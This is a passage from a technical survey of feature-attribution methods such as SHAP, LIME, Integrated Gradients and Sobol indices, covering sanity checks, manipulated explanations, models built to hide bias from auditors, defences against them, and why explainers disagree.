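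*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes JBshap, which uses a single baseline but multiplies each output by the probability of the input that produced it. For the model with the extra term, the output of 101 at (1, 0) becomes 0 because that input has a probability of zero. With a baseline of (0, 0), the contributions at (1, 1) are (1/2, 1/2). They add up to 1 rather than 2, the difference between the two original outputs, because both outputs have been halved. The user needs a good estimate of each input's probability, and a feature that the model ignores can still get credit if it affects that probability.

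The interventional version is better for checking whether a model uses a feature, and the conditional version is better for measuring how informative the feature is about the model's predictions on real data. Many disagreements about SHAP arise because people call both properties "importance".

### Adoption and cost

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the LIME and SHAP papers have more than 100,000 citations between them and calls the two methods the most common explainers in practice. The European Medicines Agency's reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines also names SHAP and LIME as examples of analyses that developers can provide for models that are hard to interpret. Citations and official recommendations show that a method is popular and easy to obtain, but they don't show that its users choose a suitable background or read the signs correctly.

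SHAP takes little computation for trees and small models, but a lot for large language models. *Rule of Thumb*, which proposes a rival method, reports that by default SHAP makes 500 extra calls to the model for every prediction it explains, and LIME makes 5,000. If each call costs a cent, a company that uses a language model to screen 10,000 job applications would pay $100 for the predictions and another $50,000 for the SHAP explanations.

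Even 500 calls may be too few for a long text. If each of 2,000 tokens is a feature, KernelSHAP has to estimate 2,000 contributions from 500 outputs, so the regression has no unique solution without further assumptions. Users can add a penalty that sets most contributions to zero, or treat whole sentences as features, as ContextCite does. Some commercial models also return only an answer such as "yes" or "no", without a probability. Most deletions then leave the answer unchanged, so each call reveals very little about which words mattered.

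## 2018 to 2020: experiments in which explainers failed

In 2017, researchers still judged many saliency maps by eye, as Smilkov and colleagues had done with SmoothGrad. By that standard, Guided Backpropagation was one of the best explainers. It calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, which produces a crisp outline of the object instead of scattered bright pixels.

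In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the maps from several explainers with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. They found some of the maps strikingly similar to that output, so a crisp outline in a map may have little to do with the network.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

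Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a network's weights hold everything it has learned, so an explainer that gives nearly the same map after random numbers replace the weights cannot help anyone find faults in the trained network. In their main test, they randomised the layer closest to the output, then each layer below it in turn until no trained weights remained, making a new map at each stage. They used Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

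The plain gradient changed when the network's weights were randomized. So did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions of an image. Guided Backpropagation did not change even when every weight was random, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's values by Grad-CAM's.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of these labels. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing. Their gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit.

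A simple network shows how an outline can appear without any learning. The network moves one filter, a 3-by-3 grid of weights, across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which of the nine units covering it are active. In a uniform area, such as a clear sky, the same pattern of units is active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it, even if the filter's weights are random. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, cite other early work which found that Guided Backpropagation reconstructs image features instead of explaining the prediction.

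### What happened to the signs

The results for Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the values. When they took absolute values, the maps stayed similar after several stages of randomisation, and the shape of a bird in one photograph remained visible. With the signs kept, the correlation between the original and new pixel rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

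Taking absolute values can make the explanations of two models with opposite outputs identical. Reversing the signs of the example model's three coefficients gives −4·x1 + x1² − x1·x2², whose output is always the negative of the original's. At (3, 1), its Integrated Gradients contributions are (−4, −2), while the original's are (4, 2).

In a preliminary paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had claimed more broadly that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped develop Integrated Gradients, traced the result for that method to two choices in the analysis in a note on the paper (2018).

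One was the use of absolute values, and the other was the inclusion of black pixels, which make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical digit image. With a black baseline, these pixels all get a contribution of zero, whatever the network. Two maps that share so many zeros have a rank correlation close to 1 even if their other values are random.

Without the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. It stayed above zero because Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so bright pixels tend to have large values in both maps. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

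An unsigned heatmap from Integrated Gradients can look much the same for a trained network and one with random weights, even though the signed attributions are unrelated. Sundararajan and Taly tested this only on images of digits. They agreed that heatmaps need more care, because people look at them and not at the numbers.

### Objections to the randomisation test

In many test images, the object is the only thing to highlight. If a trained network and a random one both respond to a white digit on a black background, their maps may be similar even when the explainer works. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) therefore introduced tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random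 network, but only the espresso for the trained one.

Yona and Greenfeld relied on example maps instead of similarity scores, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test also conflicted with occlusion tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP, a method Binder had helped to develop, did poorly when the researchers randomised weights. But they did much better than the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients at finding the regions that most affected the prediction when blurred.

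Noise accounts for part of the conflict. Researchers often compare maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is low when two maps do not vary together. Plain gradients are noisy, which lowers the SSIM between their maps and helps them pass the test. An explainer that drew new random noise each time would also pass, with an SSIM close to zero, although its maps would explain nothing.

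Randomising from the top also leaves some of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers filter out the grass in a photograph, the grass cannot affect the layers above, and a correct explanation should give it no importance before or after randomisation. Some networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its class scores often remained correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

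Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, because partly blurred photographs are unlike the training data. Other researchers tried to avoid that problem by retraining the model on altered images. The randomisation test can still detect an explainer that ignores the weights on every task, but an explainer whose map changes more under this test is not necessarily better.

Researchers still use the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it among measures of fidelity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only alongside other measures because of its known shortcomings. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients to a network similar to the weather model GraphCast, also compares each explanation with the input to check that it is not just a copy.

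The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result of a randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that one explainer's maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, out of a maximum of 1. But the top 10 per cent of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about as much as expected by chance.

### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

Other experiments kept the network fixed and altered the image. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) started with 512 photographs that a network classified correctly. They searched for changes that would alter the explanation but not the predicted class, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice.

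Even after random changes of this size, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000. This figure overstates the damage, because the overall shape of the maps did not change much. Deliberate changes were far more effective and could move the highlighted area, in one photograph from a lorry to a cloud above it. The gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were all vulnerable, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate. All three tests used absolute values, so they show changes in which pixels seemed important, not in their signs.

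Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose in advance what the new explanation would look like. They searched for an altered image x′ that made this quantity as small as possible:

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ·‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the explanation, g is the network's output, and γ sets how strongly the search discourages changes in the output. The researchers made barely visible changes to a photograph of a dog that gave it the explanation of a photograph of a cat. They made another explanation display the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six explainers, including LRP and Integrated Gradients, on 100 images each. No classification changed, and the network's output typically changed by about 0.001.

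### Curvature

Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the failures to the network rather than to the explainers. The gradient correctly measures the slope at both the original image and the altered one, but the two slopes differ because the network's slope can change a great deal over a very short distance.

The same thing happens in the example model over a longer distance. The output is 6 at both (3, 1) and (2, 1), but the gradient is (−1, 6) at the first point and (1, 4) at the second, so the sign for x1 flips. Integrated Gradients changes less, from (4, 2) to (4.67, 1.33), because it averages slopes along the path from the baseline.

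For a small change δ in the input, the change in the gradient is approximately

H·δ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At (3, 1), the rows of H are (−2, 2) and (2, 6). Multiplying H by the change (−1, 0) gives (2, −2), which is exactly the difference between the two gradients. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient never changes. In an image network, tiny changes to many thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient.

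Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect with contours. On a hiking map, a contour line joins points of equal height, and the steepest way up is at right angles to it. Where the line bends sharply, someone can walk a few steps along it, staying at the same height, and find that the steepest direction has turned. Inputs with the same output likewise form a contour, and the gradient is at right angles to it. The researchers proved that, for a smooth network,

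change in the gradient's direction ≤ largest curvature × distance along the contour

The contours of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners, where the curvature has no limit.

### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues' remedy is to round off these corners when calculating the explanation. They replace each ReLU with the softplus function:

softplus(z) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz))

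A large β gives almost the same curve as a ReLU, and a smaller one rounds the corner. Lowering β also lowers, in proportion, the limit on how far the gradient's direction can turn. The researchers found that a β of about 1 worked well. The original network still makes the predictions.

In the small ReLU network from earlier, raising x1 from 0.49 to 0.51 made the gradient jump from (2, 1) to (0, 2). With softplus and a β of 1, the same change moves the gradient only from (0.77, 1.37) to (0.76, 1.39). These gradients are stable, but neither is close to either of the original network's gradients. As with SmoothGrad, the method explains a slightly different model.

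In the experiments, lowering β brought back the original explanations of manipulated images. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, but it needed 10 to 50 passes through the network, while lowering β needed only one. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can try to manipulate the smoothed explanation directly, though Dombrowski and colleagues found this substantially harder.

In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed manipulation among the common failures of feature attribution and called it well documented.

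### Models that hide discrimination

The owner of a model can also change an explanation by changing the model instead of the input. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows mathematically that real data determine a model's slopes only in the directions in which the data vary. For the earlier model x1 + x2, whose two features are always equal, adding 10·(x1 − x2) changes the gradient from (1, 1) to (11, −9) but leaves every real prediction the same.

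A related weakness of LIME and SHAP is that a program can learn to recognise many of the artificial, off-manifold inputs they use. A dishonest owner could then apply one rule to real people and a harmless rule to inputs that seem to come from an auditor's explainer.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built such models in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* to demonstrate the danger. The models were meant to decide real cases purely by race or gender, but they used a single unrelated feature on artificial inputs. The last two columns of the table show how often the explainers no longer ranked the sensitive feature as most important in cases held out from training.

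| Dataset | Cases | Sensitive feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants in a Florida county | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | White share of the population | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

In one COMPAS case, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the coefficient for the unrelated feature went from 0 to 0.42. Changing the width of LIME's neighbourhood did not help.

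SHAP did better when the harmless rule used two unrelated features. Race then lost the top rank in 67 per cent of cases in COMPAS and 71 per cent in Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, which makes SHAP spread contributions over several features when none stands out.

The models designed to fool SHAP also followed the biased rule less consistently than those designed to fool LIME. On real cases, the LIME models always made the same decisions as the openly biased models, while the SHAP models agreed with them in 91 per cent of cases for COMPAS, 80 per cent for German Credit and 75 per cent for Communities and Crime. SHAP's worst result in the table therefore comes from a model that often failed to apply the rule it was designed to hide.

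The experiment used extreme models that relied on one sensitive feature, and it counted a deception as successful if that feature merely dropped from first place in the importance ranking. It did not measure how common such deception is, but it shows that an auditor cannot rely on a harmless-looking explanation from LIME or SHAP when the model's owner has a reason to deceive them.

### Defences

The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists better sampling among the main defences. A model cannot easily treat artificial inputs differently if they look like real cases. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020), Saito, Capel and colleagues created LIME's inputs with a generative adversarial network, which learns to imitate real data. On three datasets, this version detected biased models more accurately than ordinary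 LIME.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compared the deceptive models to cars that reduced their emissions only during official tests. They tried several ways of generating realistic inputs and, to make the test harder, let those models train on the same kinds of inputs. Two of the generators made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Many features in that dataset are shares of a population that must add up to 100 per cent, and the generators probably failed to reproduce such strict relationships.

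The improved sampling also considerably changed LIME's explanations of models that were not designed to fool explainers, but it hardly changed SHAP's. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's older sampling method was already fairly robust, which Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja considered a reason to prefer it in sensitive cases.

An auditor can also look for signs of deception. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compared a model's output for each artificial input with its outputs for the most similar real cases. These outputs differ unusually often if the model applies different rules to real and artificial inputs. On the three datasets that Slack and colleagues had used, the method flagged every deceptive model and no honest ones.

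For LIME, however, honest models had suspicion scores of up to 0.11 and deceptive ones started at 0.12, so a cut-off chosen in advance could easily have failed. For SHAP, honest models scored no higher than 0, and deceptive ones again started at 0.12.

Carmichael and Scheirer also discarded suspicious inputs and generated new ones before calculating the explanation. They scored how well LIME's ranking matched the features a COMPAS model really used. The score was 0.31 for an honest model, fell to 0.10 for a deceptive one and returned to 0.31 with this defence. The method requires an independent sample of real cases, which a company might not want to give the auditor.

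Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the original COMPAS experiment and obtained nearly identical figures. They then combined the two methods by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. LIME resists deception until a model becomes good at recognising artificial inputs and then fails abruptly, whereas SHAP starts to fail earlier but more gradually. The combination started to fail at about the same point as LIME, but declined gradually.

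Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build a model specifically to deceive the combination, so its resistance to such a model is unknown. Multiplication also loses information about direction, because two negative values have a positive product. AXE, an evaluation method that Rawal and colleagues proposed the same year, is another way to detect manipulated explanations.

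## From 2014: variance-based sensitivity analysis meets feature attribution

In 2014, three years before SHAP appeared, the statistician Art Owen proposed using the Shapley value in sensitivity analysis to solve a problem with Sobol indices, which don't add up to 1 when inputs interact. In the example model, the first-order indices leave out the interaction and add up to 5/6, while the total indices count it twice and add up to 7/6. Owen's method treats the inputs as players in a game and divides the variance among them, so their shares add up to exactly 1.

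### Shapley effects

The value of a set of inputs S is the variance in the output that those inputs explain:

v(S) = Var(E[f | the inputs in S])

With x1 spread evenly from 0 to 4 and x2 from 0 to 2, x1 alone explains 1/3 of the variance, x2 alone explains 1/2, and both together explain all of it. Adding x1 first contributes 1/3 and adding it second contributes 1/2, for an average of 5/12. The same calculation for x2 gives 7/12.

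*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) restates Owen's theorem for independent inputs. Each input receives its own share of the variance, plus an equal part of every interaction it belongs to. For x1 this is 1/3 + (1/6)/2 = 5/12. An input's Shapley value always lies between its first-order and total indices. The paper also cites a 1980 forerunner that divided the variance explained by a linear regression among its predictors, averaging each predictor's contribution over every order of adding them.

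Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) introduced the name "Shapley effect" in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. They found that when inputs depend on each other, first-order and total indices can mislead even if analysts report both. Suppose the model is x1 + x2, with normally distributed inputs that have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. Each first-order index is 0.9, because knowing one input reveals most of the other. Each total index is only 0.1, because little uncertainty remains about one input once the other is known. The total index is therefore smaller than the first-order index it is supposed to include. The Shapley effects are 0.5 each.

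Shapley effects are never negative, because learning another input cannot reduce the variance explained. They also stay the same if an analyst replaces income with its logarithm, or makes any other reversible change of scale. But an input that the model ignores can receive credit. Owen and Prieur show that if the model's output is just x1, and x2 has a correlation of ρ with x1, the effects are 1 − ρ²/2 for x1 and ρ²/2 for x2. With a correlation of 0.8, the unused input gets 32 per cent of the variance.

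Early programs for computing Shapley effects went through every ordering of the inputs. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reduced the number of steps for N inputs from on the order of N!·N to 2^N, or from about 36 million to about a thousand for ten inputs. Machine-learning researchers had meanwhile developed a closely related measure, SAGE, which divides a model's predictive performance among its features. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) shows that SAGE gives the Shapley effects if the target is the model's own output and the loss is squared error.

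### The same parts, divided two ways

SHAP and Shapley effects divide different quantities. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) explain that a value function tied to one input explains one prediction, while a value function based on variance measures importance over the whole dataset. For independent features, both can be calculated from the functional ANOVA decomposition, which splits the example model into a constant of 16/3 and three other parts.

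| Part | Value at (3, 1) | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| f1, x1 alone | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| f2, x2 alone | −2/3 | 1/2 |
| f12, the interaction | −1/3 | 1/6 |

Shapley effects divide the last column. SHAP divides the middle one by the same rule, giving each feature its own part and an equal share of each interaction:

φi = Σ fS(x) / |S|, over every set S that contains feature i

The SHAP values at (3, 1) are therefore 5/3 − 1/6 = 1.5 for x1 and −2/3 − 1/6 = −5/6 for x2, the same as those found earlier by averaging over orders. The rule works because, with independent features, the expected output given some of the features is the sum of the parts that involve only those features. Each part is then like one of the simple games in Shapley's proof, whose value is zero unless all their members are present.

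A part of the function can be negative at a particular input, but its variance cannot. SHAP values therefore have signs and Shapley effects do not. The rankings can differ too, since x2 has the larger Shapley effect but the smaller SHAP value at (3, 1). The two measures are still linked by an exact formula. Because the ANOVA parts are uncorrelated,

Shapley effect of xi = Cov(φi, f) / Var(f)

where the covariance is over all inputs. A feature has a large Shapley effect if its SHAP values tend to be high when the output is high and low when the output is low.

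The decomposition can also greatly reduce computation. In *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025) calculate exact Shapley values for a type of model built from ANOVA components. They do this for both single predictions and the variance, in time that grows with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each added feature. The models' predictions include uncertainty estimates, so each local Shapley value also has a variance.

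### Features that depend on each other

When features are dependent, the ANOVA parts are generally no longer all uncorrelated. Statisticians instead impose a weaker condition, hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each part to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its features. Neither x1 nor x2 alone can then predict any of the interaction f12, although f1 and f2 may be correlated with each other. Statisticians had proved that such a decomposition exists under certain conditions, but they had no explicit formula for its parts for general dependent features.

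*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) shows how to construct the Hoeffding decomposition for features that are either 0 or 1. Its parts are built from simple functions that equal +1 or −1 divided by a multiple of the probability of the observed values, and least squares gives the weight of each function. The decomposition is unique if every combination of values has a positive probability.

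Suppose two such features each equal 1 half the time and agree in 80 per cent of cases, and the model is x1. The new decomposition then has only two parts, the constant 1/2 and f1 = x1 − 1/2. Sharing them out gives contributions of (0.5, 0) at (1, 1). Conditional SHAP gives (0.35, 0.15), because x2 helps to predict x1. The new decomposition accounts for the dependence without crediting x2, which the model doesn't use.

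But if x2 is an exact copy of x1, the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) never occur and the theorem no longer applies. The function x1 − 1/2 could be assigned entirely to x1, entirely to x2, or half to each, giving contributions of (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) or (0.25, 0.25). All three satisfy the condition. Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to choose, and use a penalty that favours simple solutions. Missing combinations are normal in practice. For example, a three-category feature stored as three columns of zeros and ones uses only three of the eight possible combinations.

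*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to features with any number of categories. The same condition guarantees a unique answer. Solving for every interaction is practical up to about 10,000 combinations of feature values, or 13 yes-or-no features. For larger problems, the method uses only the combinations that occur in the data and favours terms with few features.

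*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) covers continuous features. It assumes that each feature has a limited range and that the joint probability density stays between two positive constants throughout the box formed by those ranges. Correlated features can meet this assumption, but features with impossible combinations of values cannot. For example, the theorem doesn't cover an applicant's years in their current job and total years of work, because the first cannot exceed the second. In the paper's experiments, parts with one or two features often captured most of the output's variance, and the single-feature parts agreed closely with SHAP-based explanations.

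### Sobol indices for images

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, avoid this problem by applying Sobol indices to random masks instead of to the pixels. Each mask divides the image into an 11-by-11 grid and gives every region an independent number m between 0 and 1. The masked region is

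m × original + (1 − m) × baseline

so a region can fade part of the way to black. The method then follows these steps:

1. Draw two sets of N masks, A and B, from one of Sobol's evenly spread sequences.
2. For each region i, copy the masks in A but take the value for region i from B.
3. Run the model on the image under every mask.
4. For each region, average the squared difference between the outputs for A and for the altered copy, then divide by twice the variance.

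Step 4 estimates the total Sobol index. The method requires N·(d + 2) runs for d regions. The main experiments used N = 32 and d = 121, for a total of 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs per image.

In the example model, masking (3, 1) towards (0, 0) gives total indices of about 0.90 for x1 and 0.13 for x2. They were 1/2 and 2/3 over the full ranges of the inputs. The order reverses because x1 now varies from 0 to 3 and x2 only from 0 to 1. The variance comes from the masks, so the result depends on the baseline and on how the masks vary.

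The index has no sign. Fel and colleagues offer a variant that multiplies it by the sign of the region's occlusion effect, which takes about one more run per region. In the example both signs are positive, although the slope for x1 at (3, 1) is −1. The variant also shares occlusion's weakness with the photograph of two dogs. The Sobol index can be large for both dogs, but the sign of each score depends on a tiny change in the output, and if that change is exactly zero, the signed score is zero too.

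One test was deletion, which removes the top-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the model's score falls. The table gives results for four networks on 2,000 photographs, and lower values are better. RISE, the main competing method, also uses random masks but needs 8,000 runs.

| Network | Sobol | Signed Sobol | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.127 | 0.123 |
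| VGG16 | 0.109 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.095 |
| EfficientNet | 0.104 | 0.147 | 0.119 | 0.091 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.107 | 0.141 | 0.114 | 0.093 |

The unsigned method beat RISE on all four networks with half as many runs. Integrated Gradients did better on three of them, but it needs access to the network's gradients.

Adding the sign made deletion scores worse but often improved results in the pointing game, which measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. On one collection of photographs, with VGG16, the signed version scored 89.8 per cent and the unsigned version 87.7 per cent. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.6 per cent. Fel and colleagues suggest that the sign helps when a photograph contains several kinds of object, because hiding an object other than the target may cause most of the variance.

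For film reviews, occluding one word at a time worked better than both versions. The random masks removed about half the words, often including the ones that decided the classification. When Fel and colleagues changed the masks to remove about 5 per cent of the words, the method roughly matched occlusion.

### SensX

Morris's paths through the input space start at random points. Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal (2025), in *Sensitivity Based Model Agnostic Scalable Explanations of Deep Learning*, adapted them to single predictions by starting every path at the explained input. Their method, SensX, first sets a range for each feature, then tries 50 neighbourhood sizes around the input, with 1,000 random points in each. It chooses the size beyond which further widening hardly changes the median output. It then picks random end points in that neighbourhood and walks to each one, changing one feature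 at a time in random order. A feature's score is the average, over all walks, of

|change in output / change in the feature|

Taking the absolute value removes the sign, but the same runs would also give Morris's signed mean, as Aggarwal and colleagues point out. For the example model, with the full ranges as the neighbourhood, the SensX scores are about 1.19 for x1 and 5 for x2. The signed means would be about 0.17 and 5, so the positive and negative effects of x1 mostly cancel. These scores are slopes, so they depend on the features' units.

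Choosing the neighbourhood takes 50,000 model runs with the default settings, and each walk takes as many runs as there are features. This takes little computation for a table with ten columns, but for a colour image with 150,528 input numbers, one walk took up to 7 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, so 100 walks could take almost 12 hours. Aggarwal and colleagues could not run SHAP on such an image because it needed at least 33 terabytes of memory, though grouping pixels into patches would have avoided this.

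For a network trained to recognise smiles, the highest scores were around the mouth. Randomly changing the 1,514 highest-scoring of the 150,528 input values was enough to bring the network's confidence below 50 per cent. The maps also showed a grid matching the 16-by-16-pixel patches into which the network divides an image. This may reflect a bias in how the network processes the patches. But halfway through a walk, half the pixels are random, so many of the measured effects come from images unlike any photograph.

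The later version, *SensX* (Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal, 2026), reports a test on artificial data in which the relevant features differ from one input to another. SensX's two top-ranked features were both relevant in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for the best version of KernelSHAP or Integrated Gradients. The ANOVA account suggests one reason why SHAP may perform poorly on such data. For example, a model of three independent coin flips might return x2 when x1 is 1 and x3 when x1 is 0. At (1, 1, 1), changing x3 alone cannot affect the output, but its SHAP value is 1/8, because SHAP also averages over cases where x1 is 0. The SHAP value of x1 is zero, even though x1 determines which of the other two features the model returns. *Regional Explanations* likewise argues that Shapley values can fail to identify locally important features even when the features are independent and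 the calculation is exact.

SensX needs no baseline, but the user must still decide how far each feature may reasonably vary. In the 2025 experiments, those ranges came from the training data. The 2026 paper argues that such ranges are easier to justify than a reference input, particularly for systems that chain several models together. In one such system, which analysed tissue images, SensX showed that the predictions relied partly on grid marks left by an earlier processing step.

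### Is interpretation a form of sensitivity analysis?

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine-learning researchers have overlooked decades of relevant work. They describe machine learning as a chain of functions. Training turns data and settings into a model, and an explainer turns the model, some data and its own settings into an explanation. An analyst can study how any output in this chain responds to any earlier input, such as how LIME's coefficients change with the kernel width or how a model's error changes with its training settings.

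One practical consequence of the argument is that machine-learning researchers could adopt screening with Morris's method. Sensitivity analysts also decide what "important" should mean before they choose a measure. Scholbeck and colleagues observe that in machine learning the definition often follows by default from the choice of method.

Whether the claim is true depends on how broadly "sensitivity analysis" is defined. Scholbeck and colleagues define it as the study of how inputs influence a model's output. This includes contributions measured from a baseline, since moving from the baseline to the explained input is a large change in the input. The definition fits less well when a method uses the network's internal structure. Two networks with identical outputs for every input must respond identically to every change in their inputs, but DeepLIFT can give them different contributions, so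 those contributions must partly describe how the network is built. Guided Backpropagation is even harder to call a measure of sensitivity, because its maps barely changed when researchers randomised the weights. Scholbeck and colleagues say that network-specific methods typically express some notion of sensitivity, but they do not claim to cover every possible interpretation.

Conditional SHAP raises a different problem, because it can credit a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Shapley effects, which come from sensitivity analysis, can do the same when inputs are dependent, so both fields share this problem.

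The purposes also differ. In the flood model, the river's flow rate is uncertain, and so is the output. A lender explaining a refusal already knows the applicant's income. The explainer introduces any variation in it, so a share of variance lacks the direct use it has in the flood model.

Rawal and colleagues present their explainer, Rule of Thumb, as an outright exception. It ranks features by how well they predict the model's output, and they compare it to an ablation study, which removes part of a system to see how much worse it performs. Scholbeck and colleagues would probably disagree, because they count dropping a variable and checking how well a model still fits as sensitivity analysis.

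## From 2022: why explainers disagree and what a sign can establish

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explainer, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed.

Almost none of the 25 objected to differences in size. All but one thought numbers from different explainers were not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. They objected when two explanations picked different top features or ranked them differently. For 19 of the 25, opposite signs on a top feature also counted as disagreement.

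One interviewee had seen two explanations of a refused loan. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. Both signs could have been correct, because a feature's slope and its contribution can have opposite signs. In the lender's formula from earlier, missed payments have a slope of −30 points but a contribution of +15 for the refused applicant.

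### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six scores. Four of them look only at each explanation's top k features, meaning those with the largest numbers when signs are ignored. Feature agreement is the share of the top k that two explanations have in common. Sign agreement also requires the signs to match:

sign agreement = (features in both top-k lists with the same sign) / k

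Rank agreement requires a shared feature to have the same position in both lists, and signed rank agreement also requires the same sign. The other two scores compare how two explanations order any set of features the user cares about. One is the usual rank correlation, and the other is the share of pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

In the example model, the gradient is (−1, 6) and Integrated Gradients gives (4, 2). With k = 2, their feature agreement is 1, because there are only two features. Their sign agreement is 1/2, because only x2 has the same sign in both, and their rank agreement is 0.

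The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, Input×Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on four collections of data.

| Data | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 4,937 defendants | 7 | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees |
| German Credit, 1,000 loan applicants | 20 | The same four |
| AG News, 127,600 sentences from news articles | Words | A recurrent network |
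| Photographs of objects | Pixels or patches | ResNet-18, an image network |

They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, and for COMPAS they calculated exact Shapley values. Random sampling therefore explains little of the disagreement they found.

On the two tabular datasets, the gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure slopes, agreed strongly with each other. So did Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, which measure contributions. But the two groups disagreed strongly. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, so features that one explainer ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom of the other's list.

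Explainers generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has more features, and they disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression. Disagreement was severe for news sentences, where most pairs of explainers had rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence.

Agreement between explainers varied widely on photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a sign agreement of 0.92. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on how finely an explainer divides the image. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because they used patches for one set of explainers and pixels for another.

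### How practitioners choose

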